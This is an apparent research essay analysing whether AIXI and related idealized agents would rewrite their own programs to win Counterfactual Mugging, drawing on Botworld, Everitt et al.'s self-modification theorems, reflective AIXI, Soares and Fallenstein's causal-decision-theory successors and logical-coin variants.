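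Counterfactual Mugging isn't among the paper's examples, so applying the three theories to it requires an additional model. Suppose the hidden state makes the agent a payer or a refuser with equal probability. On tails, a payer pays 99% of the time and a refuser pays 1% of the time. On heads, Omega gives the prize to payers, and the agent then takes one of the two available actions with equal probability, though neither has any effect.

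Under all three theories, the agent should refuse to pay once the coin has landed tails. Being a payer can no longer win it the prize, so it is choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing. It is in the same position as an agent that has already looked into the box.

Before the toss, SCDT and SAEDT agree with AIXI. If the coin lands heads, the agent makes no decision about paying, so it learns nothing about its type and the chance of the prize is 50%. Planning to pay is therefore worth −$50 + $2,500 = $2,450, compared with $2,500 for planning to refuse.

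SPEDT looks as though it should give a different answer, since Everitt and colleagues describe it as updating on "the kind of agent I am". Its formal definition doesn't deliver this here. To condition on a policy, SPEDT keeps every history in which the agent's actions match the policy and discards the rest. A history that starts with heads contains no decision about paying, so it survives whether the policy is to pay on tails or to refuse. The chance of the prize on heads is 50% either way, and SPEDT also gets $2,450 and $2,500. (If one type is likelier than the other, the choice of policy can shift SPEDT's estimate of the coin itself. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar trick, in which an agent plans to act improbably if it rains in order to make rain seem less likely. They reply that most such policies aren't time consistent.)

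The common claim would be true of an agent that treated its disposition as a fact about itself and reasoned from it. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × 0.99 × $10,000 − $50 = $4,900 to such an agent, and a disposition to refuse is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50. If the agent then updated on tails and compared −$100 with $0, it would refuse, contrary to its earlier judgement. It therefore has a motive to bind itself, even when it has no contract to sign.

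If offered a contract before Omega's prediction, SCDT, SAEDT and SPEDT would all sign at any price c below $2,450, because signing is worth $4,950 − c and not signing is worth $2,500. The evidential agents could rely on themselves to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but here they know they would refuse on tails. If 99% of payers and 1% of refusers would make a promise that carried no penalty, the evidential agents would make it too. They would take making it as good news about their type and value it at $4,950, even though they planned to refuse. A reliable Omega would predict the refusal, so they would get less than they expected.

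Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, bring AIXI itself closer to the evidential view. Their equations show that even if an agent is uncertain of its own policy, its predictions of percepts given its actions still match AIXI's up to a constant factor, as long as it assigns weights to policies and environments independently. Their "joint AIXI" drops this independence by using a single universal distribution over whole histories, including actions, so a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts what the agent does.

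Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would learn well in practice. They prove that it can fail to learn an environment that returns each action as the reward, but only if an adversary picks the actions. They describe its beliefs as encoding a kind of sequential action-evidential decision theory, and note that this rule is arguably short-sighted because it doesn't condition on decisions the agent intends to make later. So in Omega's bet, without a binding action, joint AIXI would plan to refuse, just as AIXI would. Before the toss, paying on tails is only an intention, and after heads the agent will never have to make that decision, so its plan for tails can't raise the expected prize in either case.

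## Whether AIXI can represent and carry out a change to itself

An AIXI that knew about Omega's bet before the toss would pay almost $4,950 for a contract that bound it to hand over the $100. Rewriting its own program could bind it in the same way. But signing a contract is an ordinary action, while nothing in AIXI's definition connects its actions to its program. Whether AIXI can choose to rewrite itself depends on what its outputs can affect, and on whether any of its hypotheses describes what would happen afterwards.

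### The Precommitment game

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released a toy world called Botworld for studying agents that modify themselves. Its creators, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, thought the usual split between agent and environment might suit such agents badly, because a real agent is part of its environment. Botworld's robots move around a grid, and each has a small computer that stores its program and memory in numbered registers, which other robots can inspect.

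The Precommitment game uses two cells and lasts five steps. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. A second robot starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The game calls this robot Omega, but it predicts nothing, so "the trader" is a clearer name here. The player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell are holding at the end. Rob can't take the $100 by force, because the trader has shields. But the trader will swap cargoes if Rob proves in advance that it will keep its side of the deal. The winning sequence is:

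1. Rob moves into the right cell, where the trader can inspect it.
2. Rob shows the trader registers that will make it drop its cargo on the next step and do nothing else.
3. Rob and the trader both drop their cargo.
4. Rob picks up the $100 cargo.
5. Rob carries it back to the left cell.

The trader can't simulate Rob's whole program, so it looks only at the first eight registers. One of them must hold the command to drop the cargo. Others must hold a loop that waits for the next step, a short program that copies the command into the output register, and another waiting loop. After that last loop ends, Rob may run anything. No robot that intends to cheat can pass this check, though an honest one may also fail it.

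A short program written for this one game wins it easily, so a more interesting test is a general learner such as AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Suppose Rob runs AIXItl, which reads from the input register and writes to the output register. Even when the game repeats many times and keeps Rob's registers between rounds, giving AIXItl plenty of time to learn, it never gets the $100. AIXItl chooses only what goes into the output register, and that choice can't put the required programs into the other registers. An uncomputable AIXI in an uncomputable Botworld would fail in the same way.

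A related game uses heat instead of registers. If Rob and its partner cooperate, each gets 2 points. Rob can get 3 points by exploiting a cooperative partner, who then gets 0, but working out how takes a long calculation that warms Rob up. To protect itself, a wary partner defects whenever Rob is warm, which gives both robots 1 point. AIXItl works through a vast number of programs at every step, so it is always warm and gets 1 point instead of 2. A commenter suggested that Rob could calculate hard in every round and still cooperate most of the time, so that the partner could learn nothing from its heat. The game's author replied that this doesn't help against a partner that has openly committed to defecting whenever Rob is warm.

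In both games, the other robot reacts to something that AIXItl's outputs don't control. Nesov's Omega, by contrast, considers only what the agent would output on tails, so any program that would pay qualifies, regardless of what is in its registers or how hot it runs. AIXI loses Omega's bet because it gives the wrong output, and control over its own code would matter only as a way of fixing that output in advance.

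### Objections to the game

An earlier, simpler version of the game lasted three steps, and the other robot wanted Rob's code to be exactly the smallest program that never acts. One critic objected that AIXI is a learning agent and shouldn't be judged on a single short game. The Precommitment game avoids this problem by repeating the rounds. Nesov's bet can't do that because Omega comes only once, so AIXI must have learned whatever it knows about the effects of rewriting itself somewhere else.

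Another critic attributed AIXItl's failure to the wiring. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs a part that turns AIXItl's output into movements, and the builder decides what this part can do. If it can't move the robot to the right, no program, however intelligent, will reach the cell on the right. A builder could also connect AIXItl's output to the registers that hold its program. The critic also pointed out that people would do badly in these games too, since nobody can turn their brain into a fixed list of commands by force of will.

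The game's author agreed that a builder could wire the robot this way, but said the result would no longer be AIXItl. After its first output, the robot would run whatever program that output had installed. The proofs about AIXItl, such as the proof that its predictions improve with experience, don't cover that program. People's failure doesn't excuse an ideal agent. Another participant expected the rewired robot to perform very poorly, because it would start without a good model of self-modification and would almost certainly replace itself with something useless. The short winning program avoids this only because its programmer knew the rules.

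One reader proposed a safer arrangement in which AIXItl outputs a program that the robot runs for a while in AIXItl's place. The programming language guarantees that the program will stop and prevents it from accessing a backup copy of AIXItl, which the robot reloads afterwards. The trader's check seems to allow this, because Rob may run anything after the last waiting loop, including the instruction to reload. But AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and a trader that insisted on inspecting where the backup is stored could cause problems.

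Whether AIXI can carry out a rewrite therefore depends partly on how its builder wires it. The ordinary wiring doesn't allow a rewrite, but different wiring would allow at least one. The harder problem is whether AIXI would recognize that it was rewriting itself.

### How a rewrite looks from inside AIXI

Suppose a builder gives AIXI an action that replaces its program with the rule "always pay Omega". To an observer, AIXI stops running when it takes this action. AIXI's formula can't express that directly, because it has a "max" at every later step until the end of AIXI's life, which amounts to assuming that AIXI will go on choosing. The formula has no sum over other ways AIXI's later actions might come about.

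However, a hypothesis about the environment can also produce the same rewards if, from some step on, AIXI's outputs have no effect and another process controls whatever they used to control. A participant in the Botworld discussion pointed out that AIXI's hypotheses already include worlds like this, with the other process as the successor.

Take a program in which the rewrite works and Omega pays on heads only if AIXI has made it. Before the toss, AIXI's formula gives:

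- rewrite: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × max(−$100, −$100) = $4,950
- don't rewrite: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × max(−$100, $0) = $0

The two amounts after each "max" are what AIXI gets on tails if it outputs "pay" or "refuse". After the rewrite they are the same, because the output no longer has any effect. The environment is chronological, since the prize depends on something AIXI did before the toss. For AIXI, the rewrite is equivalent to giving Omega a binding answer, because in both cases it presses a button and the environment takes $100 on tails. AIXI doesn't have to believe that paying on tails is sensible, or even that the machine being rewritten is itself.

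So AIXI can represent this rewrite, but it is less clear that AIXI would expect it to work. Suppose AIXI has learned a lot of physics and knows about the machine that receives its percepts and emits its actions. A natural program for predicting its percepts simulates the whole physical world, except that AIXI's action sets the signal on the machine's output wire, whatever happens inside the machine. In this program, the wire would still carry the action AIXI chose even if a laser cut the machine in half or the machine's code were rewritten.

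One participant had long argued that AIXI could learn about its own body as it learns any other fact. They gave up that view after working through an example like this one, but a closer reading of AIXI's definition later made them unsure again. The game's author concluded that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory match its own calculations, but wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting them, because it assumes it will go on acting as AIXItl.

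A program in which the rewrite works needs extra bits to describe the handover. Suppose AIXI is weighing two programs, one in which the rewrite does nothing and Omega never pays, and another, n bits longer, in which the rewrite works as above. AIXI's credence in the longer program is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), so the rewrite is worth making if $4,950/(2ⁿ + 1) is more than the rewrite costs. The handover can take up to 12 extra bits if the rewrite costs $1, but only five if it costs $100.

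AIXI can't tell by observation which program is correct, because both predict the same percepts until it tries the rewrite. Watching other robots change their behavior after a rewrite wouldn't help much, because the shorter program can describe those robots accurately and still make an exception for AIXI's own output wire. As a commenter put it, hypotheses about a handover would have to dominate AIXI's predictions before it had seen any handover.

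A rewrite can also go wrong. Let s be AIXI's credence that it works, b its credence that it breaks the machine, and L the reward AIXI would lose if the machine broke. Ignoring the rewrite's cost, AIXI makes the rewrite only if s × $4,950 is more than b × L. If L is $1 million, s must be more than about 202 times b. AIXI can't learn b by trial and error if one error would destroy it. The participant who described the successor hypotheses suggested giving an AIXI-like agent an instinct for self-preservation, or a guardian to keep it from harming itself until it knows enough. Both ideas are reasonable, but they give the agent knowledge or protection that AIXI's definition doesn't include.

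A successor that always pays Omega is simple, but it can do nothing else, so AIXI would lose everything it could have earned after the bet if it switched permanently. AIXI would do better with a successor that paid Omega and otherwise acted exactly as AIXI does. But AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program can act exactly as AIXI does, so none of them describes this successor correctly. Some describe computable approximations to it, but another participant doubted that these hypotheses would ever gain much weight. They are long, and they must get longer as the approximation has to match more observations.

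A temporary handover avoids this problem. A program can ignore AIXI's output just at the step where Omega asks for the money, then let AIXI act again. This program is computable, and it describes AIXI's later behavior correctly because that behavior still comes from AIXI's formula. So for a single bet, AIXI doesn't need a hypothesis about a successor as powerful as itself.

### Formal models of self-modification

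In Ring and Orseau's 2011 model, the environment can read and write the agent's code, so a predictor like Omega would fit in easily. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a different model and proves that a well-designed agent makes only harmless changes to itself, which seems to contradict the claim about AIXI.

In their model, every action consists of a world action, which affects the environment, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself. The names could be computer programs. Some policies have no name, because there are too many policies for each to be part of an action. In a parallel version, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, and its next policy is whatever is optimal for that function. The model deliberately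 exaggerates what an agent can do by letting it make any change that has a name at any time. A proof that such an agent won't harm itself then also applies to agents with fewer options.

A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1. Each step into the future multiplies this number by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for an agent at step t to value its future. With hₖ for the history up to and including step k, and k running from t onwards, they are:

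- hedonistic: the expected sum of γ^(k−t) × uₖ₊₁(hₖ), where the current policy chooses every later action
- ignorant: the expected sum of γ^(k−t) × uₜ(hₖ), where the current policy chooses every later action
- realistic: the expected sum of γ^(k−t) × uₜ(hₖ), where each later action comes from the policy in force at that step

The hedonistic agent evaluates the future with its future utility functions, while the ignorant and realistic agents use their current ones. Only the realistic agent takes into account that a new policy will change its actions.

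Each type of agent has its own theorem. For a hedonistic agent, it is optimal to adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to every history, which earns the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy may install other policies, but every action these actually take is as good, by the original utility function, as the action the original policy would have taken. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas the theorem for realistic agents covers all optimal policies.

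The paper illustrates the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. A hedonistic agent types the command because every position will then look perfect. A realistic agent foresees that its successor would have no reason to win at chess, which is worse by its current utility function, so it keeps playing.

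AIXI is closest to the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on the assumption that their actions can never affect themselves are typically ignorant. On this reading, AIXI is indifferent to becoming an agent that pays. It has a reason to seek or avoid the rewrite only under a hypothesis like the handover described earlier, because such a hypothesis treats the rewrite as an event in the environment.

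### Adding a predictor to the model

The theorem about realistic agents appears to rule out a rewrite in Omega's bet, because the original policy refuses on tails and a successor that pays does something worse by the agent's original standards. But the theorem assumes that percepts may depend on the agent's world actions and not on its self-modifications. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

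Omega's bet shows how much this assumption matters. The example ignores discounting and leaves the amounts in dollars instead of rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1. Before the toss, a realistic agent can install a policy that pays on tails or keep its own policy, which refuses. Under the assumption, the choice can't affect the prize on heads, so refusing is $50 better in expectation, just as it is for an AIXI with no way to commit. The agent therefore keeps its policy, as the theorem requires.

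If we drop the assumption and let Omega read the policy before deciding on the prize, installing the paying policy is worth $4,950 and keeping the refusing one is worth $0, so the realistic agent installs the paying policy. If the coin lands tails, its successor pays, even though refusing would be $100 better by the original utility function. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false in this case.

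The proof fails where it compares two policies percept by percept. In the proof, an installed policy that does worse than the original after some percept and no better after any other must do worse on average. That follows only if both policies face the same percepts with the same probabilities. The paying policy does worse after tails, but installing it changes what the agent receives after heads.

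The theorem and the claim about the mugging are about different environments. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent gains nothing from a successor that behaves worse when nobody rewards the agent for having one, but in the mugging Omega offers such a reward.

To reward only a real change to the agent's policy, Omega has to know what the new policy would do. Seeing the agent do something to itself isn't enough. One of the paper's examples of self-modification is a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code. Plugging in is a world action, so the environment may respond to it even under the paper's assumption. But if Omega paid on heads whenever the robot had plugged itself in, a realistic robot would plug itself in, leave its policy unchanged and refuse to pay on tails, for an expected $5,000 instead of $4,950.

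The paper also mentions cases in which a realistic agent does want to change itself. If a designer makes the agent's utility function change as it learns, the agent will want to become one that no longer learns, so that its present utility function stays in force. This is close to Dai's argument about selfish agents whose values change with each observation. In Omega's bet, by contrast, AIXI's goal of maximizing reward stays the same throughout, and its only motive for a rewrite is the prize.

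### Predicting an uncomputable agent

A further difficulty is that Omega is predicting AIXI, so AIXI needs some model of itself to work out what Omega will do on heads.

*Embedded World-Models* says that a rule like "search these strategies and follow the best" usually isn't one of the strategies it searches. It gives the example of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is based, which searches computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable. Another example is an algorithm that searches strategies within a time limit but itself runs longer than that limit. AIXItl may have the same problem, since a program that simulated it might take too long to be one of AIXItl's hypotheses.

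Any program that models an AIXI with an unlimited lifetime must be wrong about infinitely many histories. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the result would compute AIXI, which is incomputable. For the same reason, a computable Omega can't predict AIXI correctly after every possible history. If the lifetime and the set of percepts are finite, a table of AIXI's actions does exist, but there is no general method for filling it in.

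Omega only needs to know what AIXI would do on tails in this bet. An AIXI that believes the terms refuses to pay whatever its probabilities are, so Omega can predict the refusal without calculating them. Prediction becomes much harder if AIXI gives some credence to programs that reward it later for paying. AIXI's choice may then depend on the exact total weight of infinitely many programs, which no computable predictor can find in general. If AIXI rewrote itself to follow the rule "always pay Omega," its choice would be easy to predict.

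AIXI's mistakes about the simulated AIXI don't give it a reason to pay. Some of its programs for the heads case contain a computable imitation of AIXI that pays, and others contain one that refuses. Together they determine q, AIXI's credence that it will get the prize. If AIXI gives too much weight to the imitations that pay, it will overestimate its chances, but refusing is better before the toss whatever q is. If AIXI modeled itself perfectly, q would fall to 0, but AIXI would still have no reason to pay.

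### Versions of AIXI that can model themselves

Several researchers have tried to close the gap between AIXI and its hypotheses, mostly to describe agents that are part of the world they reason about rather than to make AIXI pay Omega. Wyeth and Hutter review these attempts but explicitly leave updateless decision theory out of their paper.

Reflective AIXI expands the agent's hypotheses to include programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", an idealized device that answers questions about what other programs will probably output, even when those programs consult the same oracle. To avoid contradictions, the oracle may answer at random in borderline cases. A program with access to the oracle can compute the agent itself, so the agent's hypotheses can include a world that contains an agent just like it.

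Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underappreciated. One reason is that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can keep revising its output until it settles on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when it has settled. An algorithm can therefore approximate reflective AIXI better the longer it runs. Nobody has shown as good a result for the original AIXI. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat repeated self-improvement.

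Of these versions, reflective AIXI seems the most likely to support the claim that AIXI would want to modify itself. Its hypotheses can include an Omega that uses the oracle to predict it, and a successor that pays Omega but otherwise acts as reflective AIXI does. The original AIXI can't describe such a successor. Without an action that commits it to paying, reflective AIXI would correctly expect to refuse on tails and to get nothing on heads. If it had an action that installed the paying successor, and believed that Omega would take the change into account, it would value that action at $4,950. If it hadn't made the change, it would still refuse on tails because it updates on what it observes.

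Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It looks only one step ahead, choosing the action with the highest expected value given its predictions of how it will act later. AIXI assumes it will always choose the best action in future, whereas Self-AIXI can in principle predict that it will pay after a rewrite, which makes it more like the realistic agent in the paper by Everitt and colleagues.

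The version of Self-AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter describe assigns weights to policies and environments independently, so the agent learns nothing about its environment by learning about its own policy. An Omega that pays according to the agent's disposition creates a connection between the two that these weights leave out. Self-AIXI could still take account of an Omega that responds to an earlier rewrite, since the rewrite would be part of the history. The theory also requires that the policies the agent considers possible include an optimal one. Wyeth and Hutter say that reflective oracles offer an easy way to meet this requirement.

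Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI doesn't assume that policies and environments are independent, but it can fail to learn when an adversary picks its actions. It treats those actions as outputs of a computable process, which they aren't, so the proofs that AIXI learns don't carry over. There is a partial remedy. The universal distribution's probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter found that rescaling them to add up to 1 is enough for learning any deterministic environment in the class, whoever picks the actions. They doubt that this extends to random environments, such as one with the coin toss in Counterfactual Mugging, though the question is open.

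Orseau and Ring's later model of "space-time embedded intelligence" goes furthest. In its most extreme form, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Other parts of the world can change those bits like any others, and Omega can read them. But Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The model can describe an AIXI that has become a payer, but not why it would choose to become one.

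Self-prediction is central to more recent work on embedded agents. These agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, and treat uncertainty about themselves as part of their uncertainty about the universe. They can therefore reason about other agents that run similar algorithms, and use their own choices as evidence about what those agents will do. If Omega predicted the agent by running a similar algorithm, the agent's choice might also be evidence about Omega's prediction. But the agent would need to use this evidence before the toss and have a way to commit itself to what it decided, because once it has seen tails and updated, evidence about what Omega would have done on heads can't bring it any money.

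## What the changed agent would do, and which bets come too late

An agent that rewrites itself uses its old decision procedure to choose the new one, so the new one can inherit the old one's blind spots. AIXI might turn itself into an agent that pays in some versions of Omega's bet and refuses in others. The versions in which it pays depend mainly on when AIXI rewrites itself.

### What a causal agent would become

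In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) worked out what a self-modifying agent would become if it started with causal decision theory (CDT). They were answering the natural objection to their field that a machine intelligent enough to find the faults in its own reasoning could choose its own decision theory, so its programmers wouldn't have to.

Their first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent treats the copy's choice as fixed. If it thinks the copy will cooperate with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has an expected payoff of 2p + 1, so it defects. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1.

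Suppose the agent can rewrite itself before someone copies it. The copy will inherit the new program, so the rewrite affects both players. The agent will earn 2 with a program that cooperates and 1 with its old program, so CDT recommends giving up CDT. But suppose the agent misses this chance, and each player gets another one after the copying. CDT then recommends no change, because neither player's rewrite can cause the other's, even though both run the same program and will do the same thing. The agent still wants the same outcome, but its rewrite now affects only one player.

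Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent choosing a successor at time t would choose one that forever does what would have looked best by causal reasoning at t. This successor does well when someone copies or predicts it after t. It still does badly when a prediction rests on information about the agent from before t, because nothing the agent did at t could affect that information.

### A blackmailer with the original program

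The Retro Blackmail case shows how costly this can be. An honest AI researcher can predict an agent's behavior from its source code, and has a computer virus that would cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each. Only a payment of $100 million from the agent can deactivate the virus. The researcher is risk-averse and releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay, so an agent that would refuse never faces the demand. A CDT agent does face it, because once the virus is out, it would pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million.

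If the researcher were about to steal the program, a CDT agent would gladly bind itself to refuse. In Retro Blackmail, though, the researcher already has the agent's original program. The agent can still adopt a patch that makes it refuse, and the researcher, who knows this, has to predict whether the original program would do so. The CDT agent reasons that its own decision can't affect what the researcher's copy does:

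- If the copy would adopt the patch, the researcher won't release the virus, and the agent loses nothing either way.
- If the copy wouldn't adopt the patch, the virus is coming. With the patch, the agent will refuse and lose $150 million. Without it, the agent will pay and lose $100 million.

So the patch can't help and might cost the agent $50 million. If the agent is certain that the copy would avoid the patch, it will pay up to $49 million to avoid the patch too. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent can be certain of this without contradiction, depending on how one draws the causal diagram. An agent that paid the $49 million and then gave in to the blackmailer would lose $149 million, while one that adopted the patch would lose nothing.

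The CDT agent would see no use in a patch even if it could adopt one before the theft, because the researcher works from the program the agent started with.

### How far AIXI resembles a causal agent

AIXI and a CDT agent behave alike in the simplest versions of Omega's bet. Both refuse to pay once they have seen tails, and both would pay in advance for a binding action if they expected Omega to respond to it. But Soares and Fallenstein's result is about CDT and doesn't carry over exactly to AIXI.

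Their agent knows how everything in the world works and can adopt any decision procedure. AIXI has only its weighted programs, and its builder may not have given it any action that changes its code.

AIXI also differs in what it counts as too late. A CDT agent considers whether its action could have caused Omega's prediction, while AIXI considers only which percepts will follow its action. Suppose Omega made its prediction yesterday, and today AIXI can make a free rewrite before it learns how the coin landed. Under one program, Omega pays on heads whatever AIXI does today. Under another, n bits longer, Omega pays on heads only if AIXI makes the rewrite. The longer program is chronological, because the prize comes after the rewrite, even though it describes a prediction that matches a later event. If AIXI's credence in the longer program is v, the rewrite gains it

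v × $4,950 + (1 − v) × (−$50) = v × $5,000 − $50.

AIXI therefore rewrites itself if v is above 1%, so the longer program can have up to six extra bits. A CDT agent that knew the prediction had come first would never make the rewrite. AIXI might change itself in time for bets that a CDT agent regards as lost, but only if it already gives enough weight to the right programs. If it were convinced that yesterday's prediction was already fixed, it would not rewrite itself either.

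AIXI and the CDT agent would also rewrite themselves for different reasons. Soares and Fallenstein describe the CDT agent as trying to keep its standards from changing, since its later self will judge actions by what they can cause at that later time. Before the toss, AIXI already plans to refuse to pay, so it would rewrite itself only to collect a reward that follows the rewrite in some of its programs.

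### The value of changing at different times

The table shows what an agent would expect to gain by rewriting itself to pay on tails. It assumes that the agent believes the terms of the bet, expects the rewrite to work and can make it for free. It also assumes that the agent, like a CDT agent, thinks it can't influence a prediction made from an older copy of its program.

| When the agent changes | What Omega examines | Expected gain |
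|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | The new program | $4,950 |
| After the toss, before learning the result | The new program | $4,950 |
| After learning of tails | Either program | −$100 |
| Before learning the result | An older copy | −$50 |

The timing of the toss makes no difference. Even if the coin has already landed, an agent that hasn't seen it still gives heads an even chance, and Omega can still respond to the rewrite. Whether Omega's bet "began" before the change, to use Soares and Fallenstein's word, therefore depends on when Omega obtained its information about the agent.

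Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, the rewrite only commits it to losing $100. A CDT agent choosing a successor at this point would choose one that refused to pay in this bet, even if that successor would pay in later ones.

An agent that learned of heads before rewriting itself would be willing to adopt the rule "pay on tails", because it would never have to follow it. If Omega only read the rewritten program, the agent would gain $10,000. But Nesov's Omega works out what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails. In that case the agent would have learned of tails and kept its old program, so the rewrite earns nothing.

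When Omega examines an older copy, the CDT agent treats the chance of the prize as fixed, the same mistake it makes in Retro Blackmail. It sees only an even chance of losing $100, so it would pay up to $50 to avoid the change. But a reliable Omega can work out from the older copy whether the agent will rewrite itself, so agents that rewrite themselves average $4,950 and the others get nothing. The expected loss of $50 would be real only if Omega ran the old copy without giving it the chance to change, and Omega would then mispredict the agent's behavior.

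### Committing before hearing of any bet

Nesov's agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed tails, when changing would cost it $100. To be ready, it would have to commit itself before it knew about the bet.

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a LessWrong post about updateless decision theory, describes a general commitment of this kind. The agent resolves to always act in the way it would have wanted to commit to if it had known about the problem when it made the resolution. An agent with decision theory X that makes this commitment becomes "Son of X". *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes this as "cooperating with your past self" and treats it as separate from decision theory. A person may find that a good enough reason to keep a commitment, but AIXI's formula gives no weight to what an earlier self wanted, so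 AIXI would need a rewrite to enforce the commitment.

The successor's behavior depends on the decision theory it came from. Suppose Omega offers the bet to an agent that has already made the general commitment, but says it made its prediction before that commitment. Son of CDT refuses, because the commitment can't have caused the prediction. Son of EDT, which comes from evidential decision theory, can still have a reason to pay, because making the commitment was evidence of what Omega had predicted.

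Even a small chance of meeting Omega can make the commitment worthwhile. If the agent gives probability w to a future toss of this kind, and Omega will look at the new program, the commitment is worth w × $4,950. If committing costs $1, it is worthwhile when w is above about 0.02%. This ignores any predictors that would reward the agent for refusing, and any harm the commitment does in other situations.

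AIXI has trouble representing such a general commitment. A program can describe a handover for a single bet, but it can't compute exactly what AIXI would have committed itself to in every situation. A computable rule such as "pay any honest predictor that offers odds of 100 to 1" is easier to represent, but it covers only the bets that fit its wording.

Any commitment AIXI makes would also come too late for some bets. At its first step, AIXI has seen nothing to suggest that it can rewrite itself or that a predictor might respond to a rewrite. By the time it has learned enough to see the point of a rewrite, it has also learned many other facts, and it will take all of them for granted when it commits. As the post on the four motivations points out, becoming Son of X can't justify ignoring anything the agent knew from the start. If an agent's first percept is Omega announcing tails, it had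 no earlier chance to commit.

### When the coin is a fact of arithmetic

An agent might have no such moment even if Omega gives it plenty of notice. Omega could use a logical coin, whose outcome is a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd. If the agent can work out the fact, it knows the result before anyone proposes the bet.

Let odd stand for heads and even for tails, and let r be the agent's credence that the digit is odd. If Omega responds to the commitment, binding itself to pay is worth r × $10,000 − (1 − r) × $100. This is $4,950 if the agent has no idea what the digit is, and still $1 if r is 1%. If the agent knows that the digit is even, binding itself just loses $100.

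In the discussion of AIXI under *Where do selfish values come from?*, one participant considered a bet that depends on the quadrillionth digit of pi. They argued that no version of AIXI gains from paying, yet committing to pay is still advantageous, and that AIXI therefore acts wrongly because it rules out possibilities once they contradict its observations. Someone replied that Omega would use other digits in other universes, so an AIXI that cared about the whole multiverse could still have a reason to pay. The first participant answered that once AIXI hears which digit Omega is using, the other cases contradict its observations and no longer count.

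Both were partly right, because the answer depends on when AIXI learns which digit Omega will use. AIXI's formula uses whatever each program prints, however long the calculation takes, so AIXI is never unsure of a digit just because it is hard to compute. Before Omega names the digit, AIXI's programs can differ on which one Omega will use. If the programs with odd digits and those with even digits have equal total weight, binding itself is worth $4,950, as with an ordinary coin. Suppose Omega then names the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8, and AIXI believes that Omega will calculate it honestly. Omega asks for the money in every remaining program, so binding itself is worth −$100. The argument that committing is still advantageous therefore doesn't apply to an AIXI that knows which digit Omega will use. It may apply to AIXItl, whose programs have a time limit and might not reach the quadrillionth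 digit.

Nesov had already examined this version of the bet in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. He wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not. His difficulty was explaining what Omega predicts. The 10,001st digit is 5, so Omega should pay $10,000 if the agent would have handed over $100 had the digit been even. Suppose the agent's program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. Omega can't find out what the program would do with an even digit by running it, because the calculation always returns 5. Omega therefore alters the program, replacing the result of the calculation with "even". The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent gets no prize.

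A commenter asked whether an agent should also pay if the bet depended on whether 0 is even, and later decided that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even. Omega's result would depend on the details of its code. An agent that knew those details would rewrite itself to produce the result Omega rewards, so no decision procedure could be reflectively consistent for every such bet. Nesov replied that knowledge of a distant digit is stored in one place in a program and is easy to replace, while whether 1 is even affects almost everything. The commenter also suggested a cleaner version in which Omega predicts what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even. That question has a definite answer, because Omega only needs to run the unaltered program on that input.

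*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* restates the problem with an AI that can't calculate the digit but has to write a successor that can, and that will face Omega. For this bet, the AI only has to choose whether the successor pays, which is the same as choosing whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should accept, so it should write a successor that pays even if the losing result looks as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4.

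This argument depends on the AI's ignorance. A commenter on that post pointed out that a CDT agent would never have committed to paying over a fact as simple as 1 = 1, because it would have worked out the answer in advance. Another commenter suggested that Omega should treat the agent as a payer if the shortest proof that "the digit is even" implies "the agent pays" is much shorter than the shortest proof that it implies the opposite. But this could penalise an agent just because the digit has a short proof of its own. The first commenter concluded that a logical coin may need to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent.

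Participants in a 2013 MIRI workshop looked for an agent that could handle both situations. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the conflict between a weak agent, which can't calculate the digit, and a strong agent, which finds it obvious. The weak agent should pay and the strong one should refuse, but the weak agent would write a strong successor that pays.

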